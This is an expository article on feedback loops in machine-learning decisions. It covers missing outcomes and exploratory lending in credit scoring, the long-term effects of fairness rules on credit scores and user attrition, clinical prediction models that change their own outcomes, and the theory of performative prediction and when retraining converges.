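Missing outcomes did more harm when the researchers evaluated a model. One measure was the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. When they tested only on approved applicants, their estimate of this figure was off by about 0.12. The error fell to about 0.01 when they filled in rejected applicants' outcomes at random many times, using probabilities from an earlier credit model, and averaged the results. A lender that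 tests only on approved applicants may therefore not notice that its model needs correcting.

### Lending to people the model would reject

A lender can replace the guesses with real outcomes by exploring, which means approving some applicants the model would reject. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a lender can learn the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, however small. The lender records each applicant's chance of approval so that it can apply importance weighting. It can still approve everyone the model favours and randomise only among the rest.

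In the earlier example, suppose 10,000 people from the underrated group apply and the lender approves a random 2% of them. It makes 200 loans and sees about 30 defaults. Its new estimate of the repayment rate is about 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is far enough from 75% to expose the mistake, although there is a 2–3% chance that bad luck will leave the estimate below the 80% cutoff.

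The cost depends on whether the model was wrong. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $400, so the lender breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid.

| True repayment rate | Expected result of the 200 loans | Expected result of lending to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $5,000 profit | $250,000 profit |
| 75% | $5,000 loss | $250,000 loss |
| 25% | $55,000 loss | $2,750,000 loss |

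If the true rate is close to the cutoff, the lender risks little compared with what it might gain. Random approval is much harder to justify for applicants who are very likely to default, and borrowers also bear some of the cost of a bad loan.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested randomised decisions on records of criminal defendants in Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the outcome was rearrest. The randomised policies did slightly worse than a fixed cutoff at first but had produced more total benefit after about 100 of the 200 rounds. The researchers treated the records as complete, although earlier decisions had probably left outcomes missing from them too. Releasing defendants by a coin flip would be unethical, as they noted, but experimenting with small loans is more acceptable.

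*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) describes a method that limits the risk by exploring only just below the cutoff. The lender estimates a typical defaulter's score, then sets a lower bound so that, if the estimate is right, half the defaulters between the bound and the cutoff will score below the estimate. The lender approves some applicants in this band at random. If more than half the defaulters score below the estimate, the lender lowers the estimate, recalculates the cutoff and the bound, and continues.

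They proved that the estimates eventually reach the true values, whereas a lender that never explores overestimates the typical scores of both repayers and defaulters and can end up setting its cutoff too high. The proof assumes that each group's scores follow a single-peaked distribution with a known shape and one unknown parameter. This assumption lets the lender learn about people far below the bound without lending to them. If the assumed shape is wrong, the conclusions about those people may be wrong too.

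A lender that uses bounded exploration makes fewer very risky loans but learns more slowly. In simulations, exploring at every score corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions in total. The bounded method did better when the researchers gave more weight to wrong decisions far from the cutoff. Small groups can take a long time to benefit. In one test of identifying high earners in census data, the smaller racial group had only 1,080 high earners, too few to correct the estimate fully.

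Yang and colleagues also considered small trial loans, on which the lender loses less if the borrower defaults. However, some people who would default on a large loan will repay a small one. If half of them do, 200 trial loans to the 85% group will produce about 15 defaults instead of 30, and the group will appear to repay 92.5% of the time. A group that would repay large loans only 65% of the time would appear to repay 82.5% and pass the cutoff. The lender can correct for this only if it knows how often the outcome of a trial loan differs from that of a large one. In a simplified two-period model, they proved that trial loans correct the cutoff more slowly but can cost less overall, especially when many applicants are bad risks and defaults on full loans are expensive.

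### What lenders found when they approved more people

Monedo's random loans show most clearly whom a model had been rejecting. In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical approval rate at 20% to 40%. If the model would have approved the same share of the random sample, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it normally rejected would have fallen that far behind. On that estimate, most rejections were right by the lender's standards, but roughly a fifth of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

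This calculation is rough because the figures are not fully consistent. Monedo had approved 69% of applicants in the main dataset. At that rate, even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. The random sample must therefore have come from a riskier mix of applicants, perhaps because of when or how the company collected it.

In South Africa, rejected applicants near the cutoff were better risks than one lender's staff had assumed. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with the lender, which charged about 200% a year and turned down half its new applicants. Loan officers first separated clearly unsuitable applicants from marginal ones, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal group for them to approve. The extra loans appeared to be profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. Borrowers were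 more likely to keep their jobs and had higher incomes 6 to 12 months later, although they reported more stress and depression.

The lender's senior managers had suspected that branch staff were too strict, and the result supports that suspicion. But officers approved only 53% of the applicants the computer had marked for approval, and they probably picked the safer ones. The extra loans may therefore have performed better than loans to all marginal applicants would have. Another company took over the lender before it could use the findings.

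A Nigerian phone-based lender came closer to the randomised approval that Kilbertus and colleagues propose. Between August 2019 and February 2020, it automatically approved 4% of new applicants regardless of credit score, unless they triggered a fraud warning. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) used these approvals to study how loans affected people's lives. In its survey sample, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. That figure combines people above and below the usual credit-score cutoff, so it cannot show whether the cutoff was too high.

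Competition between lenders can also reveal wrong rejections without a deliberate experiment. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied an American online platform that used more than the usual credit data. They estimated that a traditional model would have been 60% more likely to reject applicants. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted, and lending to them raised the platform's returns. The platform's own model had selected these borrowers, so they were not a random sample of the people other lenders reject.

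These cases show that lenders do reject some people who would repay. They do not show that retraining made the problem worse, because none followed a model through repeated retraining on its own approvals. Kozodoi and colleagues could follow such a loop only in simulation, since the Monedo data did not allow it. Over 500 rounds with an unchanging population, the model trained on approved applicants improved as its data grew, so the loop did not run away. But the default rate among those it would approve stayed about 6 percentage points higher on average than for a model trained on everyone. Bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that gap.

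Nobody appears to have measured a runaway loop at a real lender. A lender could look for one the same way a recommender platform could, by comparing a model retrained on the loans it approved with one that also learns from loans approved at random. It would have to test both models on loans to a new random sample of applicants after each round of retraining. That could be expensive, since about 1,300 of the 1,967 loans Monedo made at random went bad.

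## Decisions that change the people being scored, or drive them away

A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but approving an applicant can change her credit score. The score usually goes up if she repays and down if she defaults, so today's lending rule affects the scores that people bring to their next application. A model can also change the population it scores when people it serves badly stop using it. Either process can make a rule unfair even if it looked fair when engineers tested it on a fixed set of records.

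### How lending moves a group's average score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. In their main example, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the score and a default removes 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150.

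This is positive if the borrower is more than two-thirds likely to repay. Rejected applicants keep their old scores. The average change across a whole group is therefore

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves. Liu and colleagues speak of improvement if Δμ is positive, stagnation if it is zero and decline if it is negative.

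A lender usually needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than a borrower needs for their score to rise on average. If a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. A lender that only maximises profit then never lowers a group's average score, but it refuses people with a 67–80% chance of repaying, whose scores would rise on average if they got loans.

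For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.25 |
| 60 | +6.75 |
| 80 | −0.75 |
| 100 | −8.25 |

A profit-maximising lender makes 20 loans to the group. The group's average score would rise most with 40 loans and would fall with more than 78. Between 50 and 78 loans, the average still rises, but by less than it would under the profit-maximising lender. Liu and colleagues call this smaller rise "relative harm" and a fall in the average "active harm".

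### Why a fairness rule can lower scores

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the lender makes as much profit as it can.

Suppose the lender would normally approve 80% of a larger, better-off group. To reach demographic parity, it can approve fewer people from that group, more from the disadvantaged one, or both. If the disadvantaged group is a small part of its business, a few bad loans there cost less than turning away good customers from the majority. The lender therefore keeps the common approval rate close to 80%, which in the table lowers the disadvantaged group's average score. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity causes active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough and approving its members at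 the majority's normal rate would lower their average score.

Equal opportunity often leads to more cautious lending because it compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, but it can also make a lender too strict. For example, a lender might approve 20 of 100 applicants in one group, each with a 90% chance of repaying, and reject 80 with a 5% chance. It would then approve 18 of the 22 people expected to repay, or 82%. In another group, it might approve 50 applicants with a 90% chance and reject 50 with a 70% chance, reaching 45 of 80, or 56%. To equalise these two percentages at the least cost, the lender would approve fewer people from the first group, even though that group's overall approval rate is already much lower.

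Both examples assume that the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances, perhaps because it lacks repayment records for them, it already lends that group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

Liu and colleagues tested which case applied in practice using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates for Black and non-Hispanic white people. When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender needed a 91% repayment rate to break even and lent so cautiously that demographic parity did not lower the average. Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation lowered it in either case. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the 75-point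 gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting.

They also proposed an alternative to both rules, in which the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can within a limit on lost profit. In the table, a lender willing to give up half its profit from that group would make 40 loans. The alternative avoids lending to people whom a loan would probably hurt, but the lender has to predict how loans affect borrowers, which is harder than predicting who repays.

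### When badly served users leave

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 10% of requests wrong for 80 users and 30% for another 20. Its average error is 14%. If half of the second group leaves, the average falls to 12.2%, even though the model has not changed.

Retraining can then make the service worse for those who stay. Consider a new version with an error of 9.5% for the first group and 33% for the second. With all 100 users, its average error would be 14.2%, so training would favour the old version. With the 90 who remain, its average is 12.1%, and training favours the new one. The higher error may then drive out more of the second group. (A learner judged by its average error could even gain by driving such users away.)

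Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this process with the equation

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users in group k in round t, Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round, engineers retrain the model to minimise the average loss of the current users.

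A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stays the same from one round to the next. A service that starts at a perfectly fair fixed point can still drift away from it if the point is unstable, meaning that small departures from it grow.

In the researchers' simplest example, a service must choose one number θ for everyone. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the number that user wants. Training sets θ to 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Each round, a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays, which is 37% here, and equal numbers of newcomers from both groups replace those who leave.

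If chance makes the group that wants 1 larger by a small fraction ε, and the other group smaller by the same fraction, training moves θ to ε. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2ε, so the fraction of its users who stay rises by a factor of about 1 + 2ε. Combined with the group's larger size, this raises its number of returning users by a fraction of about 3ε. Returning users make up 37% of the group, so the group ends the round larger than its original size by a fraction of about 1.10ε. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round, until the model serves one group at the other's expense.

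For groups that start with equal sizes and equal losses, the general condition for instability can be written as

r + qs/k > 1,

where r is the fraction of users who stay, q is how steeply that fraction falls as losses rise, k is the number of groups, and s measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts losses from one group to another. In the example, r and q are both 0.37, s is 4 and k is 2, which gives 1.10.

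More impatient users can make this system stable. If the fraction who stayed were e^(−2 × loss), the same calculation would give 0.68. Only 14% of users would return each round, and the newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would keep restoring the balance. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best θ jumps to whatever the larger group wants as soon as the groups differ in size. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that no retention curve can stabilise the system with this loss.

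### Training for the worst-served users

The proposed remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst mix of users within some distance of the observed mix. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff. For each of the others, it subtracts the cutoff from the loss and squares the result. With a cutoff of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16. The developer needs to know the size of the smallest group to protect, but not who belongs to which group.

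Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the average loss of every group at or above a chosen minimum size. If the limit stays low enough in each round, and newcomers keep arriving from every group, no group shrinks below that size. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in a real service. In most runs of a simulation with two equal groups, chance fluctuations alone made ordinary training much less accurate for one group after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training stayed about 80% accurate.

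They also tested the method with people. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems, half in the ordinary way and half with the worst-case method, on collections of 366,361 tweets. Between 10% and 90% of the tweets in each collection were in African-American English, and the rest were in Standard American English. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. A simulation based on these answers estimated how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

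With worst-case training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. This is evidence that the training method affects how useful people find the system, but weaker evidence that it affects whether they leave, because no users actually left and the researchers assigned the dialects at random instead of recruiting people who spoke them. People who copy slang from a screen may judge autocomplete differently from people who use that slang every day.

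The method also can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data, since both produce high losses. Someone who planted misleading examples could therefore make training focus on them. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, admissions or criminal justice, because the cases with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Lending over many rounds

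*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys later research that follows such systems for longer. At Google, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to 100 steps, as Srinivasan describes in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). Under the equal opportunity rule, the lender accepted lower scores from the disadvantaged group, and the credit gap between the groups became wider than under profit maximisation. But that group also received many more loans. Whether the rule helped or harmed the group therefore depends on whether the measure is its credit scores or its access to credit.

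The simulation also showed that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it overall. Suppose the lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in each group in the first year, and 90% in the second. If one group has 100 such people in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender approves 320 of 400, or 80%. If the other group has 300 and then 100, it approves 240 of 400, or 60%.

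*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, shows that a fairer rule can reduce the lender's own later losses. An applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If she repays, her higher score makes her a more profitable customer next time, and if she defaults, the lender can reject her next time and lose nothing more. Approving slightly more people from the disadvantaged group can therefore benefit the lender in the next round, even though it looked like a loss on the original data.

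With American credit data and the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss, the lender did best in the second round by lowering its cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and leaving the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. The best cutoff for Black applicants was about 550 if a repaid loan added 150 points, and about 620 if it added 37.5. This comparison leaves out the extra defaults in the first round. The result also depends on the fairness rule, which here was to reduce the rejection rate of the worse-off group. Under a rule that narrowed the gap between the groups, the lender also rejected more white applicants, who made up 88% of the sample, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

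Judging the lender by the accuracy of its decisions can reward it for harming borrowers. In an extreme test, Valdrighi and colleagues let scores fall after a default but never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, their scores fell and they became less able to repay, which made the lender's later rejections more accurate.

### Checking fairness when outcomes are missing

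All these simulations let the researchers see every outcome, but a real lender has selective labels, meaning it sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approves. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a fairness check. If the lender looks only at people it approved, it will find that it approved 100% of those who repaid in every group, so it will always seem to satisfy equal opportunity, however many good applicants it turned away.

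Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions introduces another error. For the gap between two groups' repayment rates, the researchers proved that

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the model's average overestimate of repayment among those rejected. Suppose the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and overestimates their repayment rate by 10 percentage points, but makes no such error for group 0. If group 1's true repayment rate is 6 points lower, the estimated gap is zero.

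The true gap stays within 4 points if the estimated gap and the error term each stay within 2. The lender can't observe the error term, so the method estimates it by importance weighting from people approved under earlier versions of the lending policy. This again requires some past approvals of similar applicants. In partly synthetic tests, a learning algorithm built on this idea was about as fair and as profitable as one with access to every outcome. The finding suggests that a lender can pursue fairness over many rounds despite missing outcomes, though it does not remove the harms that Liu and colleagues described.

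### How much depends on the assumed responses

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated lending under 768 combinations of settings to find out which ones mattered. It varied the lender's rule, the cost of a default and the effects of loans on scores, and measured the largest increase in the gap between two groups' approval rates. The choice between profit maximisation and equal opportunity explained about 77% of the variation in that increase, and the gap grew less under profit maximisation. The assumed score penalty for a default explained only about 1%.

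The percentages depend on the range of values tested, so they don't show that the assumed responses are unimportant. A repaid loan added between 8 and 20 points and a default removed between 16 and 40, far less than in Liu and colleagues' example. The measure also subtracts the initial gap, so a lender that starts with very unequal approval rates and keeps them appears to do well.

The same method gave different answers in two other simulations. In a simulation of opioid prescribing, patients with high risk scores made more hospital visits, which could raise their scores further. The choice between two types of machine learning model explained about 97% of the variation in how far men's and women's risk scores diverged. In a policing simulation, the most important factor was an assumption about the world. This was the share of crime that police discovered outside the predicted hot spots,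 and it explained 69% of the variation in how unevenly the software treated districts.

The conclusion can also depend on what happens to rejected applicants' scores. Liu and colleagues assumed that these stay the same, whereas the 2026 study of lenders' later losses assumed that they fall by 50 points. With a 50-point fall, an applicant's expected score is higher after a loan than after a rejection whenever her chance of repaying is above 44%, instead of 67%, so many loans that seemed harmful become the better option. Liu and colleagues considered the real effect of a refused application small compared with that of a default, which favours the 67% threshold. Refusals might do more harm by discouraging people. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust denials or after seeing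 how the lender treats their peers.

The lender's later gains also depend on whether a higher score reflects a better chance of repayment. The 2026 study assumed that a borrower whose score rises by 75 points becomes as likely to repay as anyone else with the new score. If the loan improves her record but not her finances, the lender will overestimate her chance of repaying the next one. Karlan and Zinman's experiment in South Africa suggests that credit can improve people's circumstances, but it did not measure how a first loan changes the chance of repaying a second, which the simulations require.

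## Predictions that change their own outcomes, and when retraining settles

Doctors treat patients to change what happens to them, so medical records reflect both how ill patients were and how much the treatment helped. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on the records of pneumonia patients to find out which patients could safely recover at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

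No model had influenced those records, but a deployed model can create the same illusion. If it warns doctors about dangerous symptoms and they save the patient, the record links those symptoms with survival. The next model trained on such records then underestimates how dangerous the symptoms are. Fybish and Susnjak call such a loop self-negating because acting on the prediction makes it less likely to come true, whereas in a self-fulfilling loop it becomes more likely.

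### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated the self-negating loop with 130,000 admissions to intensive care in New York and Boston. In one scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on the first to predict which patients would die, and simulated doctors using it in the next. Each time the model correctly predicted a death, the simulation changed the outcome to survival with a fixed probability of at least 5%. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They always set the cutoff for an alert so that the model caught 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors for whom it raises no alert.

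An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), details the largest loss. Doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model predicted, but specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. That drop is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and much of it may come from the simulation's other assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe then die of neglect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model. The model predicts 900 of those deaths and doctors prevent 45, but neglect kills about 40 of the 3,960 patients who would have survived and for whom the model raised no alert. Those 40 had looked healthy, so the model can catch 90% of all deaths only by raising many more alerts.

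Averaged over all periods, the loss was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48. Performance fell mainly in the first one or two rounds of retraining and then roughly levelled off, so this loop did not run away.

Vaid and colleagues tried marking, in the next model's input, the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. They also tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither repair fully restored specificity. Using one model can also distort the data for a different model built later. In another scenario, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the researchers then built a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths, and the new model lost 8–15% of its specificity.

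The evidence closest to a real deployment comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020 the hospital has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. To help decide whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers' observations best matched a simulation in which alerts saved about 10% of the patients they correctly identified.

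In the simulations for CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not.) Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the training data seemed to help. However, this removes both false alarms and patients whom the alert saved, so every flagged patient left in the data has a bad outcome, which could make the next model too confident.

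A hospital's model can also lose accuracy if it is never retrained. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Its AUC was 0.852 in 2019 and fell to 0.799 by 2024 without retraining, compared with 0.838 with weekly retraining. The test replayed past records, so it measured the benefit of adapting to outside changes but not the harm from any feedback.

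### When a false alarm comes true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop in which doctors give palliative care to patients who the model wrongly predicts will die. The simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. If doctors trusted the model completely, every false alarm became a recorded death. After each update, the researchers reset the cutoff so that the model appeared to flag 20% of survivors. The true false alarm rate still kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC stayed about the same.

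A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients would survive with normal care. The first model flags 180 of them, and all 180 die. The record now contains only 720 survivors, so the next cutoff flags the 20% of these who look sickest, as well as everyone like the 180 who died. Among the next 900 patients who would survive with normal care, the model flags 324, or 36%. After another round of retraining, it flags 49%. The model ranks patients in the same order throughout, so its AUC stays the same.

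This calculation resets the cutoff on the newest records alone. In the simulation, adding all the older data slowed the rise. Retraining on only the past year was one of the worst choices, although earlier research had recommended it for coping with a change of record system at the same hospital. When Adam and colleagues replayed the records in chronological order, a model updated every year under feedback had a lower AUC than one trained on 1996–97 and never updated. Forgetting old data also speeds up the runaway in the urn model of patrols.

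The assumptions that doctors trust the model completely and that every false alarm leads to a death are both extreme. The rise was much smaller when the simulated doctors were more sceptical.

In that loop, a wrong model becomes worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues studied models that are accurate from the start. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the people who benefit from it.

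Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival is still 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones. Following the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

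In numerical experiments that varied the effects of treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and such policies did not require extreme treatment effects. The experiments used only generated data, so they show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does. In the simplest case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, one can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm.

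| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The bottom row describes many warning systems. If one works, high-risk patients do better than before, so the gap between the groups shrinks and the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

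Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no treatment change that affects outcomes. But a hospital that sees the mismatch may just retrain the model. The new model correctly predicts 20% survival, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and the next set of records matches the prediction.

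The error can then outlast the conditions that caused it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it would have treated none of them. The hospital also couldn't tell from its records which patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about, but in both cases the record shows a patient who died as predicted.

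### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of these effects. Prediction is performative if deploying a model changes the distribution that it is meant to predict. As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases after its deployment. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, its performative risk is

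PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To find it, one would have to judge each candidate on the data that this candidate would itself produce. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call the usual process of retraining repeated risk minimisation. At each step,

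θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ).

Retraining evaluates every candidate model on data that the current model produced, so it can settle on a stable model without showing that another model would have produced better data.

In one of their examples, half the pupils in a school would have a 60% chance of passing an exam if nobody made a prediction, and the other half would have a 40% chance. Teachers respond to predictions, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% moves the pupil's real chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. If the model predicts 60% for the stronger half, 62% of them pass. The next model predicts 62%, and 62.4% pass. Retraining settles at a prediction of 62.5%, which equals the share who then pass.

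The performatively optimal model instead predicts 66.7% for the stronger half and 33.3% for the weaker half, although their actual chances become 63.3% and 36.7%. These predictions are too extreme, but they make the results easier to predict, so the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 instead of 0.2344. For the school, this gain in accuracy matters less than the effect on pupils, because the optimal model raises the pass rate of the stronger half and lowers that of the weaker half.

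"Optimal" refers to prediction error, not the welfare of the people involved. Suppose the cancer hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is above 50%. The model that predicts 60% and 20% is stable. It is also performatively optimal for squared error, because a group with 20% survival is easier to predict than one with 40%. A perfectly calibrated forecast has an average squared error of 0.16 at 20% survival and 0.24 at 40%. A better search for the performatively optimal model would therefore still have led the hospital to the harmful policy.

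### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if

ε × L/γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases must shift to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes by one unit. The third constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and must be greater than zero, a property called strong convexity. Retraining settles if the data shift little enough when the model changes and the loss curves sharply enough around its minimum.

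The proof compares two starting models. After each is retrained once, they are at most ε × L/γ times as far apart as before. If this factor is 0.5, models that start 16 units apart are at most 8 apart after one round and at most 1 apart after four. When the factor is below 1, every starting point therefore leads to the same stable model. For a single prediction with squared error, L equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This matches the simple retraining equation, where video forecasts settle if the model's influence β lies between −1 and 1.

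All of the conditions are necessary. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best parameter is always at one end of the permitted range, and even the weakest influence of predictions on outcomes can make retraining jump between the two ends forever.

A sudden change in treatment can have the same effect. Suppose asthma patients with pneumonia always survive in intensive care and always die at home, and a hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk of death is at least 50%. If the model predicts no risk, the hospital leaves them at home and they die. The next model, trained on those deaths, predicts certain death, so the hospital admits them and they survive, and the model after that predicts no risk again. No stable model exists, because even a tiny change in predicted risk reverses every outcome if it crosses 50%.

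Decision-makers who compare predictions with a cutoff often create such jumps, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The problem is milder when predicted risks are spread widely around the cutoff, because a small change in the model then moves only a few people across it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for losses that meet their conditions, the distance between the stable model and the optimal one is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when influence is weak. This supports the common practice of retraining, but only if minimizing prediction error is the right goal.

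Keeping old data can also help retraining to settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a model trained on data from several earlier rounds converges for a wider class of problems than one trained on the latest round alone. On the road whose delay is 10 minutes without a forecast and falls by 1.2 minutes for every minute predicted, retraining on only the latest data produces ever wider swings. If engineers give equal weight to the last two rounds, forecasts that start at 5 and 4 minutes continue with 4.6, 4.8, 4.3 and 4.5, and settle near 4.5. Averaging works here because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It would not stabilize a reinforcing loop with an influence of 1.2, because the errors there all have the same sign.

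### A penalty that tames strong influence

These guarantees mostly cover models with limited influence on outcomes, but a platform's ranking may affect clicks more than an item's quality does. In July 2026, Hardt proved that retraining can still find something useful when that influence is large. The analysis starts from the simple retraining equation, in which the average outcome is a fixed signal s plus β times the current prediction.

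The extra ingredient is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. Engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback. Let m be the average outcome under the current model. Apart from a constant, the average loss for a new prediction a is

(a − m)² + δa²,

where δ is the size of the penalty. The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Since m equals s + β × current prediction, each retraining is a linear update:

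next prediction = (s + β × current prediction)/(1 + δ).

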